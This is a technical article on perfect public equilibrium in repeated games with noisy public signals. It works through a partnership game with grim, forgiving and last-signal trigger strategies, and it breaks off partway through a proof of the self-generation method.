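# Perfect public equilibrium in repeated games with public monitoring

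## The model, public strategies and the definition

A repeated game models a long relationship in which the same players face the same one-shot game every period and can base their behaviour on what happened earlier. Economists use such models to study cartels, contracts that no court will enforce, and governments whose promises may not be credible. In the simplest version, all players see exactly what everyone did in the previous period. In real relationships, people often have less information. For example, a business partner sees whether the project went well but can only guess how hard the other partner worked. A game has imperfect public monitoring when all players see the same noisy signal of past behaviour and none of them sees the others' actions directly.

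Perfect public equilibrium (PPE) is the standard solution concept for repeated games with public monitoring. It is a profile of strategies, one per player, in which players act only on the signals everyone has seen and nobody gains by deviating after any sequence of those signals. Much of the theory goes back to two papers. In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) analysed equilibria through the set of payoffs they can produce. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) found conditions under which sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on them.

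### Actions, signals and payoffs

The stage game is the one-shot game that the players repeat. Each player $i$ simultaneously picks an action $a_i$ from a finite set, and these choices form an action profile $a$. A public signal $y$ is then drawn from a finite set $Y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid a)$. Everyone sees $y$, and the next period starts. Only the players' memories link the periods, since no capital or inventory carries over.

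Wolitzky (2024), in *Lectures 5—6*, uses a partnership game to show how this works. Two partners each choose effort (E) or shirking (S), with these expected payoffs (the row partner's first):

| | E | S |
|---|---|---|
| **E** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **S** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

A partner's payoff is exactly 1 higher from shirking than from effort, whether the other partner exerts effort (3 rather than 2) or shirks (0 rather than −1). If the partners met only once, both would shirk and get 0, although each would get 2 if both exerted effort.

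The signal is either good or bad. It is good with probability $p$ if both partners work, $q$ if one does and $r$ if neither does. Wolitzky assumes $p > q > r$ without giving numbers; here we use $p = 0.9$, $q = 0.5$ and $r = 0.2$. On average, a bad signal then occurs in one period in ten when both partners work, and a good signal occurs in one period in five when neither does, so neither signal proves what either partner did.

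There is a catch. People normally notice what they earn. If a partner who worked received exactly 2 when the other worked and exactly −1 when the other shirked, her bank statement would reveal the hidden action and the signal would be superfluous. The usual way out is to treat the numbers in the table as averages. What player $i$ actually receives in a period is some $r_i(a_i, y)$, which depends only on her own action and the public signal, and the entry in the table is its expected value:

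$$u_i(a) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid a)\, r_i(a_i, y).$$

One can solve for these realised payoffs in the partnership. Let $x$ be the payoff to a partner who works after a good signal, and $z$ the payoff after a bad one. The expected payoff from working must be 2 if the other partner works, so $0.9x + 0.1z = 2$, and −1 if the other partner shirks, so $0.5x + 0.5z = -1$. The solution is $x = 2.75$ and $z = -4.75$. The same calculation for a partner who shirks gives 8 after a good signal and −2 after a bad one.

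| Own action | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2.75 | −4.75 |
| S | 8 | −2 |

A partner who worked and received 2.75 learns from that payoff only that the signal was good, which she already knew. Levin's *Repeated Games II* (2006) derives the corresponding formulas for a noisy prisoners' dilemma with general probabilities.

The two equations have a solution only because the other partner's action changes the probability of a good signal. If it didn't, no payoff that depends only on one's own action and the signal could average 2 in one case and −1 in the other, and one would have to ask whether players can plausibly be ignorant of their own earnings. Wolitzky also cautions that making the signal more accurate while keeping the payoff table fixed implicitly changes the realised payoffs. If $p$ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, for example, the working partner's realised payoffs must change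 from 2.75 and −4.75 to about 2.33 and −4.33.

Players care about the whole stream of payoffs and weight next period by a discount factor $\delta$ between 0 and 1. Player $i$'s average payoff is

$$(1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \delta^{t-1} u_i(a^t).$$

The factor $1-\delta$ puts the sum on the scale of a single period. Partners who both work forever average 2, whatever $\delta$ is, while partners who both work once and then shirk forever average $2(1-\delta)$, which is 0.2 at $\delta = 0.9$. $\delta$ can represent the players' patience or, as Ali (2011) points out in *Notes for Economics 200c*, the probability that the relationship survives into the next period. A player's continuation payoff is the average payoff she expects from the next period onward, given the signals so far. Only this payoff can give a partner a reason to work, because shirking would earn her an extra 1 in the current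 period.

### Public strategies and the definition

At the start of period $t$, every player knows the public history $h^t = (y^1, \dots, y^{t-1})$. Each player also knows her own past actions, which form her private history. After ten periods of the partnership, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible public histories, but $4^{10}$, a little over a million, possible combinations of public history and one partner's private history.

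In general, a strategy maps everything a player knows to an action or a probability distribution over actions. A public strategy uses only the public history, so a player must behave the same way after any two private histories with the same signals. For example, "work as long as every signal so far has been good" is a public strategy, but "work after a bad signal only if I was the one who shirked" is not, because it depends on the player's own past action. One drawback of the restriction, which *(Ab)using Indifference* (2026) describes as ruling out atonement, is that a player who has just deviated can't make amends by behaving differently from an innocent player after the same signal.

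A profile of strategies $\sigma$ is a perfect public equilibrium if

1. every player's strategy is public, and
2. for every period $t$ and every public history $h^t$, the strategies from that point on form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by switching to another strategy while the others keep to theirs.

Shirking for ever, after every history, is a PPE of the partnership game, as the repetition of a one-shot equilibrium always is.

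Subgame perfection, the usual tool for games with observed actions, rules out no Nash equilibria here because the only subgame is the whole game. It requires a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, and a subgame must begin at a point that all players know they have reached. Suppose the first signal of the partnership is bad. Any of the four action pairs could have produced it. A partner who worked can rule out the two pairs in which she shirked, but the other partner rules out a different two, so they do not both know which pair was played. The same is true after every later signal. A Nash equilibrium can therefore be subgame perfect even if it prescribes unreasonable behaviour after some sequences of signals.

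Public strategies solve this problem. Everyone knows the public history, and if the other players' future play depends only on that history, they will follow the same strategies from here on whichever actions were actually taken. So after each public history we can determine whether the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium from that point on, even though no proper subgame starts there. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (2014) even treats the continuation after a public history as a subgame, provided that all players use public strategies.

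In the partnership, requiring perfection rules out no Nash equilibria in public strategies, because every signal has positive probability after every action profile (full support). Mailath and Morris (2006), in *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, note that under full support every Nash equilibrium in public strategies is already a PPE. If a player could gain by deviating after some public history, she could plan at the outset to deviate if that history occurs, and it occurs with positive probability. Five bad signals in a row while both partners work has probability 0.00001, so the gain from planning to deviate after them is tiny when seen from period 1, but any gain is enough to break a Nash equilibrium. Perfection can rule out equilibria when the prescribed play makes some signals impossible. Observed actions are the extreme case, and there players can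 build a Nash equilibrium on threats that they would never want to carry out.

### Why private deviations need no separate check

The definition requires equilibrium strategies to be public but doesn't restrict deviations. A partner considering cheating can use everything she knows, including her own past actions. At first sight this seems to undo the simplification, because there are a million situations to check by period 11.

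A player whose opponents all use public strategies always has a public strategy among her best replies. After a public history $h$, her future payoffs depend on her future actions and on future signals. The probabilities of those signals depend on her future actions and those of her opponents, whose actions depend only on $h$ and later signals. Given $h$, her payoff from any continuation plan therefore doesn't depend on her own past actions. A plan that is best for her after $h$ is thus best under every private history, and choosing one such plan for each $h$ gives her a public strategy that does as well as any other strategy.

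She can still learn something about her partner's past action from her own. Suppose he tossed a coin in period 1 between E and S, and the signal came out good. If she worked, the chance that he worked too is $0.9/(0.9+0.5)$, about 64 per cent. If she shirked, it is $0.5/(0.5+0.2)$, about 71 per cent. But if his strategy is public, his future play depends only on the public signals, so knowing more about his past action doesn't help her predict it. Fudenberg, Levine and Takahashi (2007) make the general point in *Perfect public equilibrium when players are patient* that when all players use public strategies, their beliefs about each other's private histories are irrelevant.

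(The argument leans on the others' strategies being public. If he let his period-2 action depend on his own coin toss, she would care about the 64 and the 71 after all.)

### One deviation at a time

That leaves public deviations, of which there are infinitely many, since a player could depart from her strategy at any combination of public histories. The one-shot deviation principle reduces the check to one-shot deviations, in which a player departs from the prescribed action at a single public history and then returns to the strategy. Under discounting, public strategies form a PPE exactly when no player can gain from a one-shot deviation at any public history. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) uses this form of the principle to analyse a provider whose actions are private and whose audit results are public.

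One direction is immediate, since a one-shot deviation is a deviation. For the other, suppose that a profile is not a PPE. Then after some public history a player can raise her average payoff by some $\varepsilon > 0$ with a different strategy, which can be chosen to be public by the best-reply argument. Ali then derives a profitable one-shot deviation in two steps. His proof is for observed actions, but both steps carry over to public signals.

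The first step shortens the deviation to finitely many periods. Let $M$ be the largest possible difference between two stage-game payoffs; in the partnership it is $3 - (-1) = 4$. Whatever the player does after the next $T$ periods can change her average payoff by at most $\delta^T M$. If $T$ is large enough that this is below $\varepsilon/2$, a deviation that lasts $T$ periods and then returns to the original strategy still gains more than $\varepsilon/2$. For a gain of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ in the partnership, it is enough to keep the first 42 periods of the deviation when $\delta = 0.9$, and the first 437 when $\delta = 0.99$.

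The second step works backward from period $T$. At each public history the player could face in that period, the shortened deviation differs from the original strategy in only one action. If the difference is profitable at any of these histories, it is a profitable one-shot deviation. If not, replacing the deviating action with the prescribed one at all of them doesn't lower her payoff. The deviation now lasts $T-1$ periods, and the same reasoning applies to its last period. If this procedure never found a profitable one-shot deviation, it would end with the original strategy and a payoff at least as high as the deviation's. This contradicts the assumption that the deviation is strictly better, so a profitable one-shot deviation must exist.

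Discounting matters only in the first step. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the result to David Blackwell's 1965 work on dynamic programming. Once the other players' strategies are fixed, each player faces an ordinary one-person decision problem, and Ray identifies the property the result needs, which is that two paths that agree for long enough must have nearly the same value. Without this property, the result can fail. For example, a person receives 1 if she works in every period for ever and 0 otherwise, and her strategy is never to work. Changing her strategy in one period, or in any finite number of periods, earns her nothing, but changing it in every period earns her 1. Two paths here can agree for a million periods and still differ in value by 1. Although checking for PPE through one-shot deviations requires discounting or a similar condition, the definition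 of PPE does not, and *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) states it without specifying the payoff criterion.

One must also check every history, including those the strategies would never reach. Ali has an exercise on this with observed actions and slightly different payoffs. Each player gets 3 if both work and 1 if both shirk; if only one shirks, the shirker gets 4 and the other gets −1. Both play tit-for-tat, working first and then copying the other's last action. At $\delta = 0.3$ this is not an equilibrium, because shirking for ever averages 3.1, more than the 3 from working. Checking only histories on the path of play would miss this, because a player who shirks once and then goes back to tit-for-tat alternates between 4 and −1, which averages about 2.85. The profitable one-shot deviation comes just after the first shirk, where the player does better to shirk again than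 to work and get −1.

For PPE the check at a public history takes the following form. Let $a$ be the prescribed action profile and $w_i(y)$ player $i$'s continuation payoff if the signal is $y$. Then for every alternative action $a_i'$,

$$(1-\delta)u_i(a) + \delta\sum_y \pi(y\mid a)\,w_i(y) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)u_i(a_i', a_{-i}) + \delta\sum_y \pi(y\mid a_i', a_{-i})\,w_i(y),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the others' actions. The same $w_i(y)$ appears on both sides, because the others respond to the signal and cannot respond to the deviation. All a deviation does to the future is shift the odds between signals. When both partners are supposed to work, shirking brings 1 more today and lowers the chance of a good signal from 0.9 to 0.5, so the condition boils down to

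$$0.4\,\delta\,(w_{\text{good}} - w_{\text{bad}}) \ge 1-\delta.$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, a good signal has to be worth at least 0.28 more to each partner than a bad one.

McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2023), in *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication*, use the same shortcut for a stronger version of PPE, in which any deviation that matters must lower the player's payoff by at least some fixed amount. They impose this requirement on one-shot deviations at each public history, and the one-shot deviation principle covers longer deviations.

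There are still infinitely many public histories. Mailath and Morris describe a pure public profile (one without randomisation) as an automaton, which consists of a set of states, an initial state, an action profile for each state, and a rule for moving to a new state after each signal. Continuation play depends only on the current state, so one needs to check each state only once, however many histories lead to it. For example, the profile "work until the first bad signal, then shirk for ever" has two states.

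### How PPE relates to other equilibrium concepts

If the players observe actions perfectly, the signal simply is the action profile. Private histories then contain nothing that the public history lacks, every strategy is public, and PPE coincides with subgame perfect equilibrium. With noisy signals the natural comparison is sequential equilibrium, which requires each player's behaviour to be optimal at every point given her beliefs about what the others have done, and requires those beliefs to make sense as the limit of what she would infer if everyone made very rare mistakes. (Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a close relative that is less strict about beliefs. Levin notes that every PPE is one, and that the converse fails.)

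Under full support, every pure sequential equilibrium has the same outcome as some pure PPE, so restricting pure strategies to public ones excludes no equilibrium outcomes. Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi (2001), in *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, prove this for a game played twice, and Wolitzky sketches the extension period by period. For example, in a sequential equilibrium of the partnership, the first partner might work in period 1 and follow a strategy for period 2 that depends on her own action as well as the signal. Since she works in period 1, she never uses the instructions for "I shirked and the signal was $y$". If we replace them with the instructions for "I worked and the signal was $y$", her strategy for period 2 becomes public and the outcome stays the same.

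She would also be willing to follow the new instructions if she had shirked. Every signal is possible after every action profile, so whatever signal she sees, she still believes that the other partner took his pure first-period action. She therefore expects the same behavior from him as if she had worked, so the same action is best for her. Making the same change for the other player and in each later period gives a PPE.

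Mailath and colleagues stress the importance of full support here and give a three-player example in which it fails. Each player chooses c or d, and the signal is the number of players who chose c, without any noise. In period 1 all three are supposed to choose c, although player 3 would gain 9 by choosing d. If he does, the signal is 2. Players 1 and 2 know that somebody deviated, and each blames the other. Acting on these mistaken beliefs, both choose d in period 2, which hurts player 3 enough to deter him. No PPE can deter him this way. In a PPE the players must play a one-shot equilibrium in period 2, the last period, after every signal, and all three choosing d isn't one. Moving between one-shot equilibria can lower player 3's payoff by less than 4, which is too little to offset his gain of 9. The example therefore has a pure sequential equilibrium whose outcome no PPE reproduces and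 which gives all three players higher payoffs than any PPE. This equilibrium depends on the players' failure to agree on who deviated. If a little noise is added, so that every count is possible after every choice of actions, no sequential equilibrium comes close to it. In the partnership all the probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

When players randomise, the equivalence can fail even under full support. Kandori and Obara (2006), in *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, found that strategies which also use a player's own past actions can improve efficiency. More recently, however, *(Ab)using Indifference* considers players whose preferences depend partly on tastes that only they know. It argues that, for almost all specifications of these preferences, every perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which players don't condition their actions on their private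 tastes is a PPE.

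## Checking trigger strategies in a noisy partnership

In a trigger strategy, a player cooperates until some signal sets off a punishment. Checking whether a profile of such strategies is a PPE takes three steps and requires only school algebra.

1. Write the profile as an automaton.
2. Solve for the value of each state, which is the average payoff a player expects if play starts there and everyone follows the profile.
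3. In every state, and for every player, compute the payoff from each one-shot deviation. If any of these payoffs exceeds the value of the state, the profile is not a PPE.

For step 2, write $a(w)$ for the action profile in state $w$ and $\tau(w,y)$ for the state that follows signal $y$. Player $i$'s values then satisfy

$$V_i(w) = (1-\delta)\,u_i(a(w)) + \delta \sum_y \pi(y \mid a(w))\, V_i(\tau(w,y)).$$

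This is one linear equation per state for each player, with as many unknowns as equations, and discounting guarantees exactly one solution.

Step 3 requires one inequality for each state, player and alternative action. A two-state profile in the partnership needs four, or two if the partners are in the same position. A five-state profile for three players with four actions each would need 45. Because histories that lead to the same state share inequalities, a finite automaton gives a finite list.

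Some profiles have no finite automaton. If the partners work whenever good signals have outnumbered bad ones, the automaton needs a separate state for every possible lead. The public histories can always serve as the states, as Mailath and Morris note, but then there are infinitely many inequalities, and checking them all requires some further argument.

### Grim trigger

Under grim trigger, both partners work until the first bad signal and then shirk forever. The automaton has a working state, where play begins, and a shirking state, which play never leaves.

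The shirking state is worth 0. In the working state, a good signal keeps the partners where they are and a bad one sends them to 0, so the value $v$ satisfies $v = 2(1-\delta) + \delta p v$, which gives

$$v = \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-\delta p}.$$

A partner who shirks once in the working state receives 3 instead of 2 and lowers the probability of a good signal from $p$ to $q$. Her payoff is $3(1-\delta) + \delta q v$. This is no improvement if $\delta(p-q)v \ge 1-\delta$. Substituting for $v$ and dividing by $1-\delta$ turns the condition into $2\delta(p-q) \ge 1-\delta p$, or

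$$\delta(3p-2q) \ge 1.$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.5$, the condition is $\delta \ge 1/1.7$, about 0.588. The probability $r$ of a good signal when both shirk does not affect this condition, because signals no longer matter once both partners are shirking.

The shirking state needs a separate check. A partner who works once in that state gets −1 for that period and does not change later play, so she loses at every discount factor.

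At $\delta = 0.9$, the working state is worth 1.053 and shirking once yields 0.774, so grim trigger passes the one-shot deviation test. At $\delta = 0.5$, the working state is worth 1.818 but shirking once yields 1.955, so grim trigger fails.

Mailath and Morris put the third step in a form that is often quicker to read. Each state defines a one-shot game in which the payoffs already include the value of the future, and the actions prescribed in that state must be a Nash equilibrium of this game. For the working state at $\delta = 0.9$, the game is:

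| | E | S |
|---|---|---|
| **E** | 1.053, 1.053 | 0.374, 0.774 |
| **S** | 0.774, 0.374 | 0.189, 0.189 |

Here working is better whatever the other partner does, whereas shirking was always better in the original stage game. In the shirking state, the future is worth 0 after either signal, so the corresponding game is the original payoff table multiplied by 0.1, and its only equilibrium is for both to shirk.

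Under grim trigger, more patient partners do worse. When both work, a bad signal arrives after ten periods on average, however patient they are, and their payoffs are zero from then on. The value of the working state falls from 1.75 at the threshold of $\delta = 0.588$ to 1.053 at $\delta = 0.9$ and 0.183 at $\delta = 0.99$. Wolitzky points out that it goes to 0 as $\delta$ approaches 1.

### A trigger that forgives some bad signals

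At $\delta = 0.9$, grim trigger's punishment is much larger than necessary. Each partner loses 1.053 after a bad signal, although a loss of 0.28 would deter shirking. Wolitzky's remedy is a tolerant trigger, in which the partners respond to a bad signal by continuing to work with probability $\varphi$ and switching to shirking forever with probability $1-\varphi$.

The partners have to give up together, so they need public randomisation, a random draw that both see before they act. If each tossed a private coin, one might keep working after the other had given up. With a public draw, the automaton keeps its two states, and only the transition after a bad signal becomes random.

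The partners want $\varphi$ as high as possible, since more forgiveness means more periods of work. But if it is too high, shirking pays. At the best value a partner is exactly indifferent. A bad signal costs her $(1-\varphi)v$ in continuation payoff, so indifference requires

$$\delta(p-q)(1-\varphi)v = 1-\delta.$$

The value of the working state is the payoff from never being punished, less the expected cost of punishment:

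$$v = 2(1-\delta) + \delta v - \delta(1-p)(1-\varphi)v.$$

Replacing $\delta(1-\varphi)v$ in this equation by $(1-\delta)/(p-q)$ and dividing by $1-\delta$ leaves

$$v = 2 - \frac{1-p}{p-q} = 2 - \frac{0.1}{0.4} = 1.75.$$

Putting $v$ back into the indifference condition gives Wolitzky's formula for the forgiveness probability,

$$\varphi = \frac{\delta(3p-2q)-1}{\delta(3p-2q-1)},$$

which is 0.841 at $\delta = 0.9$. At $\delta = 0.588$ it is 0 and the profile is plain grim trigger. Below that no value of $\varphi$ works, because even the harshest version fails to deter shirking. The shirking state passes for the same reason as before.

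The value does not depend on the discount factor. More patient partners forgive more, and at $\delta = 0.99$ they can set $\varphi$ at 0.986, so that cooperation lasts 693 periods on average instead of 63. But they also lose more when cooperation ends, and the two effects cancel exactly. Shirking gains 1 and raises the probability of a bad signal by 0.4, so to offset the gain, the expected loss after a bad signal must be $1/0.4 = 2.5$ in units of the current period's payoff. Honest partners also get a bad signal with probability 0.1 each period, so they lose 0.25 per period on average, however patient they are.

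Only better information reduces this loss. If $p$ rose to 0.95 with $q$ unchanged, the loss would fall to $0.05/0.45$, or 0.11, and the value would rise to 1.89. Wolitzky shows that 1.75 is also the most each partner can get in any strongly symmetric equilibrium, meaning a PPE in which both take the same action after every public history. Grim trigger's value of 1.818 at $\delta = 0.5$ exceeds this maximum only because grim trigger isn't an equilibrium there.

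At $\delta = 0.9$ and $\varphi = 0.841$, each player is exactly indifferent between working and shirking, so a small change in the parameters could make shirking better. Lowering $\varphi$ to 0.8 makes working strictly better and reduces the value only to 1.695.

Partners without a public random draw can use a punishment of fixed length, which Wolitzky also mentions. They shirk for $T$ periods after a bad signal and then start afresh. At $\delta = 0.9$, one period is too short because the profile would be worth 1.835 and a partner would lose only 0.183 after a bad signal, less than the 0.28 needed. Two periods are enough, and the value is 1.708. The automaton has three states, one for working and one for each period of punishment. In both punishment states, the next state is the same after either signal, so a partner who works there loses 1 and gains nothing in return.

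### Work after a good signal, shirk after a bad one

A simpler forgiving strategy uses only the last signal, with no random draw or count of periods. The partners begin by working, then work after a good signal and shirk after a bad one. Once they start shirking, they continue until a good signal arrives. When both shirk, the chance of a good signal is one in five each period, so a spell of shirking lasts five periods on average.

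Let $V_E$ be the value of the working state and $V_S$ the value of the shirking state. The equations are

$$V_E = 2(1-\delta) + \delta\,[\,pV_E + (1-p)V_S\,],$$
$$V_S = \delta\,[\,rV_E + (1-r)V_S\,].$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between the states, which is all the incentives depend on:

$$D = V_E - V_S = \frac{2(1-\delta)}{1-\delta(p-r)}.$$

In the working state, shirking must not pay. As before, the condition is $\delta(p-q)D \ge 1-\delta$, which simplifies to $\delta(3p-2q-r) \ge 1$.

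In the shirking state, working must not pay, and now that is a real restriction. A partner who works while the other shirks gets −1 instead of 0, but raises the probability of a good signal from $r$ to $q$, and a good signal restarts cooperation. She prefers to shirk only if $\delta(q-r)D \le 1-\delta$, which simplifies to $\delta(p+2q-3r) \le 1$. The profile is therefore a PPE when

$$\frac{1}{3p-2q-r} \le \delta \le \frac{1}{p+2q-3r},$$

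or between 0.667 and 0.769 with the numbers used here. Mailath (2005), in *Repeated Games*, gives the same two bounds, with strict inequalities, for equilibria in which nobody is ever indifferent.

At $\delta = 0.7$ the profile passes in both states. In the working state, following it yields 1.725 and shirking yields 1.696. In the shirking state, following it yields 0.549 and working yields 0.496. At $\delta = 0.9$ following the profile is still better in the working state, by 1.514 to 1.419, but in the shirking state following it yields 0.973 and working yields 1.019. The profile fails there because a partner gains by working to make a return to the working state more likely.

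Patience usually makes cooperation easier, and here it does so even during a punishment, when the partners are supposed to shirk. A good signal is worth $2/(1-0.7\delta)$ more than a bad one in units of the current period's payoff, or 3.9 at $\delta = 0.7$ and 5.4 at $\delta = 0.9$. By working during a punishment, a partner raises the chance of a good signal by 0.3. Discounted by one period, that is worth 0.82 to her at $\delta = 0.7$ and 1.46 at $\delta = 0.9$. Working lowers her current payoff by 1 in both cases, so the more patient partner would work instead of shirking, and the players would no longer carry out the punishment.

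The one-shot games with continuation values show the same thing. Since the next state depends only on the signal, the working and shirking states share a single game, and the profile needs that game to have two equilibria, one in which both work and one in which both shirk. These are the payoffs to one partner:

| Own action, other's action | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.7 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E against E | 1.793 | 1.725 | 1.514 |
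| S against E | 1.862 | 1.696 | 1.419 |
| E against S | 0.262 | 0.496 | 1.019 |
| S against S | 0.414 | 0.549 | 0.973 |

Shirking is better at 0.6 and working is better at 0.9, whatever the other partner does. Each partner wants to match the other only at values in between.

Such a range exists only if $p-q$ exceeds $q-r$, meaning that one partner's effort improves the signal more when the other is working than when the other is shirking. Here the two differences are 0.4 and 0.3. Levin explicitly assumes this for a version of the game in which mutual work yields 1 instead of 2 and the temptation payoff is 2 instead of 3. (One line of Levin's proof prints the shirking-state inequality backwards, but the stated result is correct.) With his payoffs and the probabilities used here, the range runs from 0.909 up to 1. Whether patience stops the profile from being an equilibrium thus depends on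 the gain from resuming cooperation as well as on the signals.

Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, call a profile a Blackwell equilibrium if it remains an equilibrium for all sufficiently high discount factors. One of their arguments for this requirement is that people are often unsure how long a relationship will last. In the partnership, grim trigger is a Blackwell equilibrium, but the profile that follows the last signal is not. The tolerant trigger with $\varphi$ fixed at 0.841 stays an equilibrium at every discount factor from 0.9 up, but its value at 0.99 is only 0.778. To keep getting 1.75, the partners would have to know $\delta$ and adjust $\varphi$ to it.

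A strategy that depends only on the last signal has an advantage over grim trigger when the signal is not quite public. Suppose each partner gets a private reading of the signal, and the two readings almost always agree. If behaviour depends only on the last reading, a disagreement ends as soon as the readings agree again, and Mailath shows that the profile remains an equilibrium when the discrepancies are small enough. Grim trigger does not remain an equilibrium when $q > r$, as here. A partner who has seen a bad signal and started to shirk can't rule out that the other saw a good one and is still working. Each later good signal makes that more likely, because its probability is 0.5 if the other is working and 0.2 if not. If she starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 that the other is working, eight good signals in a row bring them to about 3 to 2. After enough good signals she would rather work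 again, contrary to the strategy.

### What a careless check misses

People who check a profile by hand tend to take shortcuts, and three of them regularly give wrong answers.

One mistake is to leave out the punishment states. At $\delta = 0.9$, the profile that follows the last signal passes comfortably in the working state, but it fails in the punishment state, where a player gains by cooperating when the strategy calls for punishment. Someone who thinks of a deviation as cheating on cooperation is likely to test only for shirking and miss this.

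Another is to test only permanent deviations, on the assumption that a player who gains by cheating once also gains by cheating for ever. Mailath and Morris describe a variant of grim trigger in which the partners ignore the first bad signal and shirk for ever after the second. Its automaton has three states, for zero, one, and two or more bad signals. At $\delta = 0.8$ these are worth 1.837, 1.429 and 0. A partner who shirks for ever from the start gets 1.667, which is less than she gets by following the strategy, but shirking only in the first period gives her 1.906. She loses 0.408 in value at the first bad signal and 1.429 at the second, so her best plan is to shirk until the first and then work until the second, which gives her 1.952. Testing one-shot deviations reveals the problem in the first state. It also shows that the variant becomes an equilibrium once $\delta$ reaches about 0.845.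 At $\delta = 0.9$ it is worth 1.551, compared with 1.053 for plain grim trigger.

Finally, as with tit-for-tat earlier, one can test only the histories on the path of play. Under full support this omits nothing. Suppose instead that $p$ were 1, so that two working partners never saw a bad signal, with $q$ and $r$ as before. Partners who follow the last signal would then work forever and get 2 each, and the shirking state would arise only after a deviation. At $\delta = 0.9$ no deviation yields more than 2 from the first period on, so the profile is a Nash equilibrium. It is not a PPE, however, because in the shirking state working yields 1.379 and shirking 1.286, so neither partner would want to carry out the threat that keeps them both working.

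A similar gap appears in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, which studies paid services that run AI models for customers. A provider puts up a deposit, random audits check whether it secretly ran a cheaper model, and each detected case costs it a fraction of the remaining deposit. If audits check 1 per cent of queries and the penalty is 20 per cent, a deposit of 500 times the saving from cheating just passes the one-shot test. After one penalty, the deposit falls to 400 times the saving, the expected penalty is only 0.8 of the saving, and cheating becomes profitable. The paper shows that a provider who always cheats then does better than one who never does. It proposes making audits and penalties depend on the provider's record, but the guarantee covers only providers who cheat at a constant rate. It is an open question whether the guarantee extends to deviations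 that vary with the history, which a state-by-state test would catch.

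## Solving the same partnership through sets of payoffs

Checking a profile state by state can show that grim trigger is an equilibrium at $\delta = 0.9$, but it can't rule out a better equilibrium, because there are infinitely many other profiles to check. Proving that no strongly symmetric equilibrium of the partnership gives more than 1.75 requires a method that deals with all profiles at once.

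Abreu and colleagues supplied a method that works with payoffs instead of strategies. They had first used it to study cartels, and a 1986 version of their paper extended it to games in which players' positions are not symmetric. The method relies on two facts. First, a player choosing an action today cares about future play only through the continuation payoff that follows each signal. Second, the game that starts tomorrow is identical to the one that starts today, so the payoffs that can be promised for tomorrow are exactly today's equilibrium payoffs. Levin compares the situation to an employer motivating a worker with bonuses, except that here no court enforces the bonuses, so each promise must itself be the payoff of some equilibrium.

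### Enforceability and decomposition

Let $W$ be a set of payoff vectors, each containing one number per player. An action profile $a$ is enforceable on $W$ if there is a function $w$ from signals to $W$ such that the inequality for one-shot deviations holds for every player when the continuation payoffs after each signal $y$ are $w(y)$. These payoffs can be any vectors in $W$ and no longer have to come from a given strategy profile.

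In the partnership, the inequality limits a partner's gap, which is how much more a good signal is worth to that partner than a bad one. Effort lowers a partner's payoff today by 1 and raises the chance of a good signal by 0.4 if the other partner works and by 0.3 if not. At $\delta = 0.9$, a partner is indifferent between working and not working at a gap of $0.1/(0.9 \times 0.4) = 0.278$ if the other works and $0.1/(0.9 \times 0.3) = 0.370$ if not.

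| Action profile | Gap for partner 1 | Gap for partner 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | at least 0.278 | at least 0.278 |
| Both shirk | at most 0.370 | at most 0.370 |
| Only partner 1 works | at least 0.370 | at most 0.278 |

If $W$ contains a single vector, both gaps are zero and the partners can only shirk. If every vector in $W$ gives the two partners equal payoffs, their gaps are equal. Then $W$ cannot enforce effort by one partner alone, because their common gap would have to be at least 0.370 and at most 0.278.

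A payoff vector $v$ is decomposable on $W$ if some $w$ with values in $W$ enforces some action profile $a$ and, for every player,

$$v_i = (1-\delta)u_i(a) + \delta\sum_y \pi(y\mid a)\,w_i(y).$$

This equation, which Wolitzky calls promise keeping, requires today's payoff and the promises for tomorrow to add up to $v$. Players may also randomise today, but then every action a player uses with positive probability must be a best reply.

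We write $B(W)$ for the set of all vectors decomposable on $W$. Adding vectors to $W$ allows more promises, so it never removes any vector from $B(W)$. A set $W$ is self-generating if $W \subseteq B(W)$, meaning that promises from $W$ suffice to support every payoff in $W$. The simplest example in the partnership is the set containing only $(0, 0)$. To support this payoff, both partners shirk today, and the promise is 0 to each after either signal.

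### Why self-generating sets contain equilibrium payoffs

The set $E$ of all PPE payoff vectors at a given discount factor generates itself. To see this, take any $v$ in $E$ and a PPE that yields it. Let $a$ be the first-period action profile and $w(y)$ the continuation payoffs after signal $y$. The players' strategies after $y$ form a PPE of the same repeated game, so $w(y)$ belongs to $E$. Nobody gains from a one-shot deviation in the first period, so $w$ enforces $a$. Hence $v$ is decomposable on $E$.

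This argument fails for sequential equilibria in which players' strategies depend on their own past actions. As Wolitzky points out, the players may then hold different beliefs after the same signals, and there is no single continuation payoff vector for a given public history.

The other half of the result is more useful. If $W$ is bounded and self-generating, then every vector in $W$ is a PPE payoff, and the proof shows how to construct the equilibrium.

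1. Take $v$ in $W$. Since $v$ is decomposable on $W$, there are an action profile for period 1 and a promise $w(y)$ in $W$ for each signal.
2. Each promise is also in $W$, so it is decomposable in turn. This gives an action profile for period 2 after each signal, and new promises for period 3. Continuing in this way specifies what everyone does after every public history.
3. The resulting strategies really do pay $v$. Apply promise keeping $T$ times, and let $w^T$ be the promise outstanding after $T$ signals. Then

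$$v_i = (1-\delta)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta^{t-1}\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(a^t)] + \delta^T\,\mathbb{E}[w_i^T].$$

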